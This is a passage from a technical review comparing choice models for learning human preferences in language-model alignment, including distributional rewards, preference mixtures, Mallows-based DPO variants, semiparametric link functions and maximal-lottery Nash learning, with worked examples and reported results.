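which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. With the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. With ten scores, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, but they differ so much on the same labels that $r^2$ is meaningful only when one compares data sets using the same version.

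A developer can also use the spread to choose between responses. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while a safe one has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response has the higher mean and would win 65% of comparisons. A cautious developer might instead compare the scores that each response exceeds 99% of the time. For a normal distribution, this 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, which is −1.33 for the harmful response and −0.10 for the safe one. The safe response has the higher score at any quantile below about 28%.

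The table gives the results for models trained on the combined labels.

| Model and rule | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal scores, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal scores, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using mean scores, both distributional models chose harmful responses more often than the ordinary reward model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which cut the ten-score model's harmful choices from 60 to 25 out of 187 without refitting the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues only scored existing responses, so these figures don't show how a chatbot trained with the rule would behave.

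The cautious rule has drawbacks that a jailbreak test can't detect. If the fitted distribution is accurate, any group that supplies more than 1% of the labels can veto a response by giving it a very low score. The normal version can even choose a response that every annotator likes less. Suppose half of the annotators value a response at 1 and half at 3, while all of them value an alternative at 0.9. Everyone prefers the first response, but its mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 give it a 1% quantile of −0.33, so the rule picks the alternative. The ten-score version would avoid this error if it recovered the values correctly.

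An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can also penalize divisive options. In a synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the people value an option above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half value it at 0. The option at 1 therefore has the highest average utility. The Bradley-Terry fit gives higher scores to options just below 0.8, which win about 90% of their comparisons, compared with 55% for the option at 1.

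### Fitting a mixture by expectation-maximization

Score distributions show that people disagree about a response, but not which opinions the same people tend to hold. Later methods have often used mixtures, which capture this by giving each type of annotator its own rewards. The analyst needs those rewards to infer which type gave an answer, but also needs to know which type gave each answer to fit the rewards. The expectation-maximization algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two problems.

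Suppose 60 people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them C, B, A. The analyst starts by assuming two equally common types of people. The strengths $e^u$ of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1 for the first type and 1, 2 and 4 for the second.

1. Calculate how likely each type is to have produced each ranking. Under Plackett-Luce, the first type ranks the responses A, B, C with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%, and the second type does so with probability 1/7 × 1/3, or 4.8%. A person who gave this ranking therefore belongs to the first type with probability 8/9.
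2. Update the size of each type by adding up these probabilities. The first type gets 60 × 8/9 + 40 × 1/9, or about 58 people.
3. Refit each type's rewards to all 100 rankings, weighting each ranking by the probability that it came from that type. Scaled to add up to one, the first type's strengths change from 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 to 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01.
4. Repeat from the first step. Someone who ranked the responses A, B, C now belongs to the first type with probability 99%.

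In general, if type $h$ has a share $w_h$ and gives ranking $i$ a probability $P_h(i)$, the first step calculates

$$\gamma_{ih}=\frac{w_h P_h(i)}{\sum_{l}w_l P_l(i)}$$

An exact update never makes the data less likely, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best. If both types start with the same rewards, each update fits them to the same weighted data, so their rewards stay identical.

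### MoPLEx on criteria and personas

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) applied this procedure to language models. It adds a small set of parameters to a shared model for each type, and the third step trains these parameters on the weighted rankings. To save computation, MoPLEx scores only a few responses exactly and estimates the other scores from gradients.

The researchers used two data sets. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They kept only prompts where these rankings differ and treated each criterion as a type. PERSONA has pairwise choices for 12 demographic profiles. All methods started from Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model.

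| Method | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | Ranking accuracy, PERSONA | Correct type, UltraFeedback | Correct type, PERSONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | 58.2% | 57.7% | | |
| LiPO, one model trained on lists | 63.3% | 57.1% | | |
| Three Bradley-Terry mixtures | 57.7–60.6% | 49.6–53.2% | 26.6–27.2% | 18.3–19.6% |
| MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 57.1% |

Li and colleagues report a 15.2% gain in ranking accuracy, which equals the average of MoPLEx's leads over the best competing method on each data set, 11.7 and 18.7 percentage points.

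An ablation on UltraFeedback removed one part of MoPLEx at a time. Replacing the mixture with a single Plackett-Luce model lowered ranking accuracy from 75.0% to 65.5%. Keeping the mixture but breaking the rankings into pairs lowered it only to 71.6%. Allowing several types therefore mattered more than using Plackett-Luce instead of Bradley-Terry. The 3.4-point drop from using pairs is barely larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was nearly three points.

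Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the annotator. MoPLEx assigns each test ranking to the type that fits it best, then uses that type's rewards to predict the same ranking. This gives it an advantage over a single model, which has only one set of rewards. If two types disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, and choosing the type after seeing the annotator's ranking tends to select that one. The scores therefore overstate how well MoPLEx would predict a new user's choices. The Bradley-Terry mixtures should have benefited in the same way, so their scores of about 50% on PERSONA are hard to explain.

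MoPLEx identified the right PERSONA profile 57% of the time, more than the choices alone can explain. A choice between two responses has only two possible outcomes, so if the 12 profiles are equally common and the prompts and responses reveal nothing about them, one choice can identify the right profile at most 2/12, or 17%, of the time. The prompts or responses must therefore have carried information about the profiles.

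In a further test on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues generated responses with the model for each type and scored them with a reward model trained on that type's true rankings. MoPLEx beat the single-model methods' win rate by 7 percentage points and the Bradley-Terry mixtures' by 4.3. This is evidence that MoPLEx can serve different types better with different policies, but the test did not measure which policy would be best for all of them together.

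### Which rankings can reveal the types

Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying types of annotator takes rankings of at least three responses. An example from Li and colleagues shows that rankings of three aren't always enough. Each population below consists of two equally common types.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First population | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second population | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

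In the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. Both populations would produce the same rankings of any three of the four responses, because rankings that leave one out can't show how the two preferences are connected.

The difference matters for personalization, because a developer who learns that a user prefers A to B should offer that user C rather than D in the first population, but D rather than C in the second. It doesn't affect a single policy that relies on first choices, pairwise majorities or the Borda count, because these are the same in both populations.

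For a mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce models, each ranking must include at least $2k$ responses for the rankings to determine the types in every case. This is Fang and colleagues' limit, restated as a ranking length. Four types require at least eight responses and 12 types at least 24, but UltraFeedback has four responses to rank and PERSONA two. In Li and colleagues' synthetic test with up to 100,000 pairwise comparisons, the trained model identified the type about as well as random guessing when there were three or four types.

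MoPLEx deals with short rankings by generating more responses and placing them all below the ones that people ranked. Li and colleagues prove that longer lists can make the types identifiable, but the proof uses the probabilities of rankings in which the generated responses can also come near the top. In the data they always come last and no annotator has judged them, so they can't provide new information about how annotators differ. The generated responses did raise ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback from 70.7% to 75.0%, perhaps because they gave the model examples of worse answers.

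The limit applies to one set of responses with unrestricted scores. A reward model can combine evidence from many prompts if it assumes that each type applies the same standards to every prompt. Recording which answers came from the same person also helps, because several pairs from one person can form a longer ranking.

### What the best of three reveals

A model can describe preferences that go together by using types or by letting the utilities of different responses be correlated across people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a probit model in which each person's utilities come from a joint normal distribution. The means describe how much people like each option on average, and the covariances describe which options appeal to the same people.

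They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot determine this distribution when there are three or more options, because the model has too many free parameters. With $n$ options, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise win rates, and the model has $n-2$ more free parameters than that, even after fixing the zero point and the scale.

For example, suppose options A, B and C have equal average utilities and equal variances. People then split evenly between any two of them, whatever the correlations. If the utilities are independent, each option is the favorite of a third of the people. But if the utilities of A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and neither is correlated with C's, C becomes the favorite of 43%, while A and B get 29% each. This is because the people who like A mostly like B too, so their first choices are divided between the two. Asking people to pick the best of the three reveals this correlation.

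Pairs and best-of-three choices together also give the probability of every ranking of three options. Whenever $j$ beats $k$, either $j$ is the best of the three or $i$ beats both, so

$$P(i\succ j\succ k)=P(j\succ k)-P(j\text{ is best of }i,j,k)$$

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine all the means and covariances, apart from the zero point and scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional model learns only from pairwise comparisons and assumes that the scores of two responses are independent. This assumption is unlikely to hold in their own data, because the instruction to avoid harm makes an annotator favor a safe response more and a harmful one less at the same time.

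Correlations help most in predicting a particular person's choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well each model could use a person's ranking of four options to predict their choice between two others. In one simulated dataset with equal average utilities and strong correlations, a logit was right 50% of the time and a probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. On real data, the gains over the logit were small, with accuracy rising from 66% to 68% in a survey where everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi and staying at 61% for ratings of jokes.

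The correlations can still change a collective decision if the developer may offer more than one option. The best single option on average depends only on the means, but the best menu also depends on whether different options please different people. For a menu with a single sushi, all the models chose fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the logit added another kind of tuna, while the probit trained on best-of-three choices included sea urchin, which divides people but appeals to those who like tuna less.

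### Several orderings inside one language model

Mixtures can also describe a language model's answers, which may change when someone asks the same question again. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven openly available models in September 2026. Each model compared all pairs of 50 items in four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has a longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, and the researchers also had human answers to these.

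The researchers first tested whether one set of scores with independent noise could explain each model's answers. If it could, then whenever A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 60% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models' answers violated this condition more often than sampling error could explain, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

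Correlated noise could explain some of these violations, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced a full cycle. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' normal model can't produce a cycle, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

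Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, which they call components. Each component also has some probability of choosing at random. The human answers to the moral dilemmas had three components, weighted by their share of comparisons, which may differ from their share of people. The largest, at 59%, ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The second, at 26%, ranks saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women.

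Google's Gemma 4 31B had one component, which resembled the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). Its smaller predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, had about two, and neither resembled the two main human components. The two Gemma models' overall rankings had a correlation of only 0.06.

Two models can also have the same overall ranking but different distributions of rankings. For example, one model might always rank four options A, B, C, D, while another uses this order 60% of the time and its reverse 40% of the time. A user who asks the second model once has a 40% chance of getting the opposite answer. In the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, although some of their components disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some components.

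The researchers checked whether the extra components were useful by predicting results for pairs left out of the fit. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Several models still appeared to have two or more components for jokes and cities, so some components may add little.

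Multiple components don't always represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third-largest of the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its main one. This looks like confusion about a fact, and averaging the components would not give a reasonable compromise.

The study had only pairwise comparisons, so it depends on the assumption that every component follows a Bradley-Terry model. Fifty items give 1,225 win rates, and the mixture has at most 254 free parameters, so recovering the components is possible in principle. In simulated data that satisfied the assumption, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. The estimate of 4.9 effective components for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas is therefore uncertain.

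### Better predictions without a new target

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when different types of people disagree, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of training can remove, but this doesn't tell a developer how to serve everyone at once. Suppose half the population picks response A over B 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time. For an anonymous person, the best prediction is 50%, and a single model can make it as well as a mixture can. The mixture has an advantage only if the developer knows something about the person or prompt, or if several pairs have win rates that no single Bradley-Terry model can match.

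MiCRo trains several rewards on ordinary pairwise labels, with weights that depend on the prompt. It then adjusts the weights using a description of what the user wants and 50 labeled examples for each attribute, such as humor or scientific rigor. On the RPR data set, its average accuracy was 82%, compared with 66% for a single reward. The gain was small for humor (88% to 91%) and large for scientific rigor (33% to 81%).

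Part of this gain comes from the extra information about the user. When Shen and colleagues trained the rewards on a much larger general data set, a single reward reached 80% on RPR and MiCRo reached 81%.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) keeps one reward for everyone but lets the strength of people's preferences, $\beta$, vary. If $\Delta r$ is the reward gap between two responses, the chance of choosing the first is the average of $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$ over a distribution of $\beta$. Training estimates this distribution along with the policy. For a gap of 1, a population split evenly between $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=3.8$ chooses the better response 76% of the time, compared with 88% if everyone has $\beta=2$.

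MixDPO therefore changes the link function. It can represent people who hold the same preference more or less strongly, but not people who prefer opposite responses. Imai and colleagues report that it improved overall performance by 11.2 points with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. On PRISM, a data set with varied annotators, it also increased the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses across demographic groups. A flatter link tends to produce larger gaps, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model ranks more pairs correctly.

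A developer who fits a mixture can train a separate policy for each type or adjust the weights for each user. To train a single policy for everyone, the developer still needs a rule for combining the types. In the following example, the developer knows both types' rewards exactly.

| Response | Reward to 60% of people | Reward to 40% | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
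| B | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first-choice rule picks A, average reward picks B, and a rule that protects the worst-off type picks C. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 0.1, training on average reward gives B a probability of 73%, while training on the worst-off type's reward gives C a probability of more than 99.9%.

A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs from this population would give B 68%. Replacing it with the true mixture and averaging the rewards would therefore barely change the policy, even though the mixture describes the population much better. Using the lowest reward instead of the average changes the policy almost completely.

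The labels can't determine that choice either. The lowest-reward rule depends on the arbitrary constants in Shirali and colleagues' argument for average reward, and adding 3 to all of the second type's rewards would make the rule select B instead of C.

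## Language models trained under different choice models

A calculated policy is what training would produce if it reached its optimum. Real training stops earlier, and a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing the choice model can change the language model's answers even when the ideal target stays the same. To measure this effect, researchers have to train language models and have someone judge their answers.

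### An objective for best choices and rankings

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, extend DPO from pairs to larger sets. Tang and Feng presented the method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Like DPO, it writes the reward in terms of the policy and substitutes it into a choice model. Let

$$h(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

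be the reward of a response $y$, without the constant that cancels. If an annotator sees a set $S$ and picks $w$ as the best, the multinomial logit gives the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{h(w)}}{\sum_{y\in S}e^{h(y)}}$$

When $S$ contains two responses, this is the DPO loss. If the annotator ranks the best $k$ responses, the loss is the sum of one such term for each of the $k$ places, as in a Plackett-Luce model stopped after $k$ choices.

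The same substitution works for other choice models. Tang and Feng also use a Mallows model, which assumes that a prompt has one central ranking and that people's rankings scatter around it. In their version, if $d$ of the $n$ responses in the set stand above a response in the central ranking, people choose it with probability

$$\frac{\phi^{d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{n-1}}$$

where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, and a higher $\phi$ means more scatter. With $\phi=0.5$ and three responses, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A logit with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 gives the same three numbers, but the two models disagree about pairs. The logit predicts that the first response beats the last 80% of the time, while the Mallows model predicts 67% for that pair and for every other pair. Only the order of the responses matters, not how far apart they are.

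### A different order from the same pairs

This difference can change which response wins. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red has a Borda count of 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs puts red first. The best-fitting Mallows ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise answers. Blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15, and the best ranking with red on top contradicts 5, so the Mallows model puts blue first, as the majority does.

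The two models agree if the data contain only first choices from the full set, because both rank options by number of first choices. In the earlier example of 100 people, both would give the order A, C, B.

The count of contradicted answers provides no useful gradient for training, because it doesn't change when a score moves slightly. Tang and Feng therefore replace each count with a smooth curve, which makes the loss depend on the size of the gaps between scores again. While the gaps are small, the smoothed loss raises red's score faster than blue's, and blue overtakes red only if training continues for long enough.

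The smoothed Mallows loss also weights surprising answers differently from DPO. If the policy's implied reward for the rejected response is 4 higher than for the preferred one, DPO gives the comparison a weight of 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The Mallows loss gives it 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a pair with equal rewards. This protects the model from mislabeled data, but it also gives little weight to surprising answers that come from a minority with different preferences.

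The Mallows loss also weights each prompt by $-\log\phi$, so prompts on which people agree should count more. Tang and Feng estimate this weight from how predictable the next word is under the language model, not from how much people disagree.

### Results on Llama, Gemma and Mistral

Tang and Feng had each language model write five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model called Skywork ranked them. They then trained Llama-3-8B on different parts of these rankings. GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng used GPT-5-mini as a second judge for Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent.

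| Choice model | Feedback used, out of five responses | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | Best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Multinomial logit | Best | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Multinomial logit | Top two in order | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows | Best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
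| Mallows | Best | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows | Top two in order | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

With the same type of feedback, changing the choice model changed the AlpacaEval win rate. Replacing Bradley-Terry with Mallows raised it by 8.5 points for pairwise comparisons. Replacing the logit with Mallows raised it by 3.1 points for best choices and 5.3 points for top-two choices. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 points.

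Richer feedback also helped, though less consistently. Under the Mallows model, going from a pair to the top two added 4.3 points. Under the logit, going from a pair to the best of five added 7.8 points, but also including the second choice changed almost nothing. Tang and Feng conclude that the top two are generally better than the best alone. Their results support this for the Mallows model but not for the logit, where the top two did slightly worse than the best alone on three of four measures.

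Most of these gains depend on the judge. After adjusting for length, the new methods scored between 2 points below DPO and 1 point above it, which suggests they won partly by writing longer answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, all six win rates were between 24.9% and 27.4%, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. Mallows trained on pairs had the highest win rate, so richer feedback had no visible benefit.

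Tang and Feng also broke each top-two ranking into the seven pairs it implies and trained DPO on them. Its win rate on held-out prompts from the training source was 52%, compared with 64% for the logit trained on the same rankings. Han and Xu's result that pairs and rankings recover the same scores assumes that Plackett-Luce is true and the fit has converged. Training DPO on the pairs took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the logit, and repeated the same responses many times, so overtraining could explain the lower win rate just as well as the choice of loss.

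Rankings of the top three or four did about as well as rankings of the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that lower ranks are noisier, an explanation also common in surveys, but the differences are within the margin of error.

The experiments on Google's Gemma-2-9B and on Mistral-7B compared only the Mallows model on the top two with methods trained on pairs, so both the choice model and the type of feedback differed.

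| Model and method | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, DPO | 56.1 | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| Gemma, Mallows | 59.8 | 55.6 | 60.9 |
| Mistral, DPO | 19.9 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| Mistral, Mallows | 37.6 | 29.6 | 16.9 |

The gain on AlpacaEval is large for Mistral, even after the adjustment for length, but it disappears on Arena-Hard.

No humans ranked or judged responses in these experiments. A single reward model supplied every ranking, so there were no conflicting opinions to combine. Bradley-Terry and Mallows should order responses the same way when they learn from one consistent ranker, although they order the colors above differently. The experiments therefore compare ways of learning one ranker's preferences, and the differences could be larger or smaller for a group that disagrees.

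### A wrong link function

RCPO changes the form of the feedback and the model of choice, but it still fixes the relation between reward gaps and choices in advance. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps pairwise comparisons but estimates this relation, called the link function, from the data.

Any policy implies a gap $t=h(y_1)-h(y_0)$ for each pair of responses. DPO assumes that people choose $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(t)$. Kallus assumes only that the probability is $\Psi(t)$, where $\Psi$ is some rising curve. One version of Kallus's method alternates between two steps. It holds the policy fixed and finds the rising curve that best predicts people's choices from the gaps, then holds the curve fixed and adjusts the policy to predict the choices better. A second version estimates the curve by averaging choices over pairs with similar gaps. A third compares pairs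 with one another, without estimating a curve, and trains the policy to give larger gaps to pairs where people chose $y_1$.

As in Yan and Yoo's semiparametric method, the data can't determine the scale of the gaps. Kallus therefore sets in advance how far the policy may move from the reference policy and rescales the gaps to fit.

A wrong curve can distort the policy without changing the order of the responses. Kallus's tests use the curve

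$$\Psi(t)=\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(t-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(t+s)\big)$$

which is logistic when $s=0$ and nearly flat around zero when $s$ is large. Suppose $s=1.5$ and responses A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A then beats B 56% of the time, B beats C 94% and A beats C 99.9%. A Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs gives gaps of 0.34 between A and B and 3.31 between B and C, so the second gap is almost ten times the first instead of twice as large.

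With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 1, training on the true rewards gives A 71% and B 26%. Training on the fitted rewards, with the penalty weight set to produce the same KL divergence from the reference, gives A 59% and B 40%. No penalty weight makes the two policies equal. The fitted rewards still rank the responses correctly, because a response with a higher true reward does better against every opponent and so has a higher Borda count.

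In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and 10 possible responses, Kallus found that all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. DPO earned less reward as $s$ increased, while the method that averages similar pairs did best throughout. A second test used the language model Qwen3-0.6B and simulated answers based on a reward model's scores for 5,000 prompts. DPO again got worse as the curve became less logistic, and the new methods were less affected. Kallus ran this test only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively.

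All of these methods assume that people share one reward and differ only in random noise. Some divided populations fit this description. In the first section's example where half the people answer at random, the win rate is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the other half's reward gap. The method could learn this rising curve, although no Bradley-Terry model fits it.

But learning the curve doesn't help with the three summaries. The pooled answers about them already fit a logistic curve, so the medium summary would still come first despite its low average reward. MixDPO has the same limitation because it also changes only the link function.

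### Using only the sign of a preference

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses another method that doesn't require knowing the exact curve. The algorithm makes a small random change to a policy's parameters, has the old and new policies attempt the same task, and collects judgments of which attempt was better. If most judgments favor the new policy, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise it moves them the opposite way. The size of the majority doesn't affect the update. The theory requires the curve to be rising and symmetric, so that attempts with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred.

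They tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with simulated preferences based on the robots' true scores. The true curve was logistic in one condition and linear in the other, where each extra point of reward raised the chance of winning by the same amount until it reached 100%. DPO, the separate reward model, and ZPG (an earlier method by Zhang and Ying) assumed a logistic curve in both conditions. The table gives average final scores.

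| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO, with repeated updates | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Separate reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG is the closest comparison with Sign-SZPO. It uses the logistic formula to convert answers into reward gaps, which determine how far it moves the parameters. When that formula doesn't fit the answers, ZPG still moves the parameters in the right direction but by the wrong distance. Its score fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 2–3%.

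The wrong assumption may not explain all of the losses. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy wins, so it assumes no curve, but its score also fell by 22% on Hopper. Changing the curve affects both how informative each answer is and whether the assumed formula is correct.

A linear curve may also distort fitted rewards very little. If the true rewards are 4, 3 and 0 and each point of difference adds 10 percentage points to the win rate, Bradley-Terry makes the second gap 3.1 times the first, close to the true ratio of 3. We therefore can't infer from these robot results how much a linear curve would change a language model.

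Using only signs can also ignore how strongly people hold their preferences when they disagree. In the earlier example, a response offends 10% of users but wins 56% of comparisons, so a majority vote over enough comparisons would keep moving the policy toward it.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

All the methods above assume that a single reward exists. Nash learning drops this assumption and works directly with win rates. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time on average.

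The idea corresponds to a voting rule from the 1960s called the maximal lottery. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\,M_{ab}\,\pi'(b)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi'$$

The maximal lottery is the safest strategy in a game where two players each name a response and the player whose response more people prefer wins by the margin of preference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning without a penalty has the same solution, provided that indifferent people choose at random.

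If there is a majority winner, the lottery gives it all the probability. If majorities form a cycle, the lottery splits the probability among several responses. In Procaccia and colleagues' example of near-duplicates, it gives $a$ and $c$ 42% each and $b$ 15%. Adding an exact copy of $c$ only divides $c$'s 42% between the two copies, whereas adding the same copy changed the winner in the Bradley-Terry fit.

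### The third color

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the rule on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to name its favorite color and trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons, one copy with RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery. Sixty percent of the simulated people ranked the colors blue, red, green and 40% ranked them red, green, blue, as in the example of five people.

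| Simulated population | RLHF answers | Maximal lottery answers |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue and green available | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Green removed | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle | One arbitrary color (green) | Each color about a third of the time |

Removing green reversed the RLHF model's answer, although preferences between red and blue had not changed. With three colors, red gains Borda points by beating green in every comparison, while blue beats green only 60% of the time. Without green, only the comparison between red and blue remains, and blue wins it. The experiment therefore tests independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in the voting-theory sense, not the choice-model sense.

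The maximal lottery was stable here because blue is a majority winner. When preferences form a cycle, its probabilities can change sharply if the set of options changes. In the first section's cycle of A, B and C, the lottery gives each option a third. Without C, A gets all the probability because two-thirds of people prefer it to B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the rule satisfies a version of IIA for lotteries, but that version concerns how the group compares two lotteries, not how often the policy gives each answer.

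The answers are near-certain partly because training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. An exact Bradley-Terry fit to this population gives red a reward only 0.31 higher than blue. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 0.2, the ideal RLHF policy would answer red 82% of the time and blue 18%.

The experiment confirms that the voting theory carries over to a language model, but in a favorable setting. The self-play method looked up the simulated win rates in a table of three colors, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. Realistic use involves far too many possible responses for a table, and probably no single response beats every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that a group of good responses may still beat everything outside it, and that a maximal lottery would choose from this group.

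A maximal lottery also does not divide probability among answers in proportion to their support. Blue gets all the probability with 60% of first choices and would still get it all with 51%. Choosing a random person's favorite would give blue 60% and red 40%.

The rule also doesn't account for how much people care. In a choice between the offensive response and its alternative, the maximal lottery would always give the offensive one. Zhang and Ying point out that the policy people most often prefer may not be the one with the highest reward. Even so, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility.

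### Training on human labels

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used real people's comparisons of article summaries. In one, a model that directly predicts the result of each comparison agreed with human ratings more often than a reward model did, and Nash learning produced better summaries than RLHF. In the other, a related method also outperformed RLHF. Both studies used Google's language model PaLM 2 to judge the resulting summaries.

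Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the preference model in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They train a policy to maximize the chance that people prefer its responses to those of the reference policy. They estimate this chance by correcting a preference model's predictions using its errors on the human labels. The estimate is "doubly robust" because it becomes accurate with enough data if either the preference model or the estimated reference policy is right.

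They ran this algorithm once with a Bradley-Terry model and once with a more general preference model that doesn't require a single score for each response. On summaries of Reddit posts, both versions clearly beat DPO and standard RLHF, so the algorithm mattered more than the preference model. On Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the version with the general model did best, while the Bradley-Terry version was about level with DPO and won 57% of comparisons with standard RLHF. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged the comparisons.

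The conversation result is some evidence that Bradley-Terry is too restrictive for real labels. But the more general model doesn't change how the algorithm combines people's preferences. Maximizing the win rate against the reference policy means choosing the response with the highest Borda count, with each competing response weighted by how often the reference policy produces it. In the color example with a uniform reference policy, the algorithm would choose red even if its preference model predicted every pair perfectly, while Nash learning from the same predictions would choose blue.

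These human labels contain real disagreement, but an automated judge applies its own standard to every answer. A higher win rate could mean that the policy learned shared preferences more accurately, or that it moved toward the annotators whose preferences match the judge's standard. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to record who gave each label and ask people from each group to evaluate the trained models.

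## Model leaderboards: how far rankings depend on the method

A leaderboard ranks language models instead of single responses. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), the best-known one, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena weights the votes so that every pair of models counts equally, however often visitors compared it. With that weighting and votes on every pair, Bradley-Terry gives the same ranking as Borda, which orders models by their average win rate.

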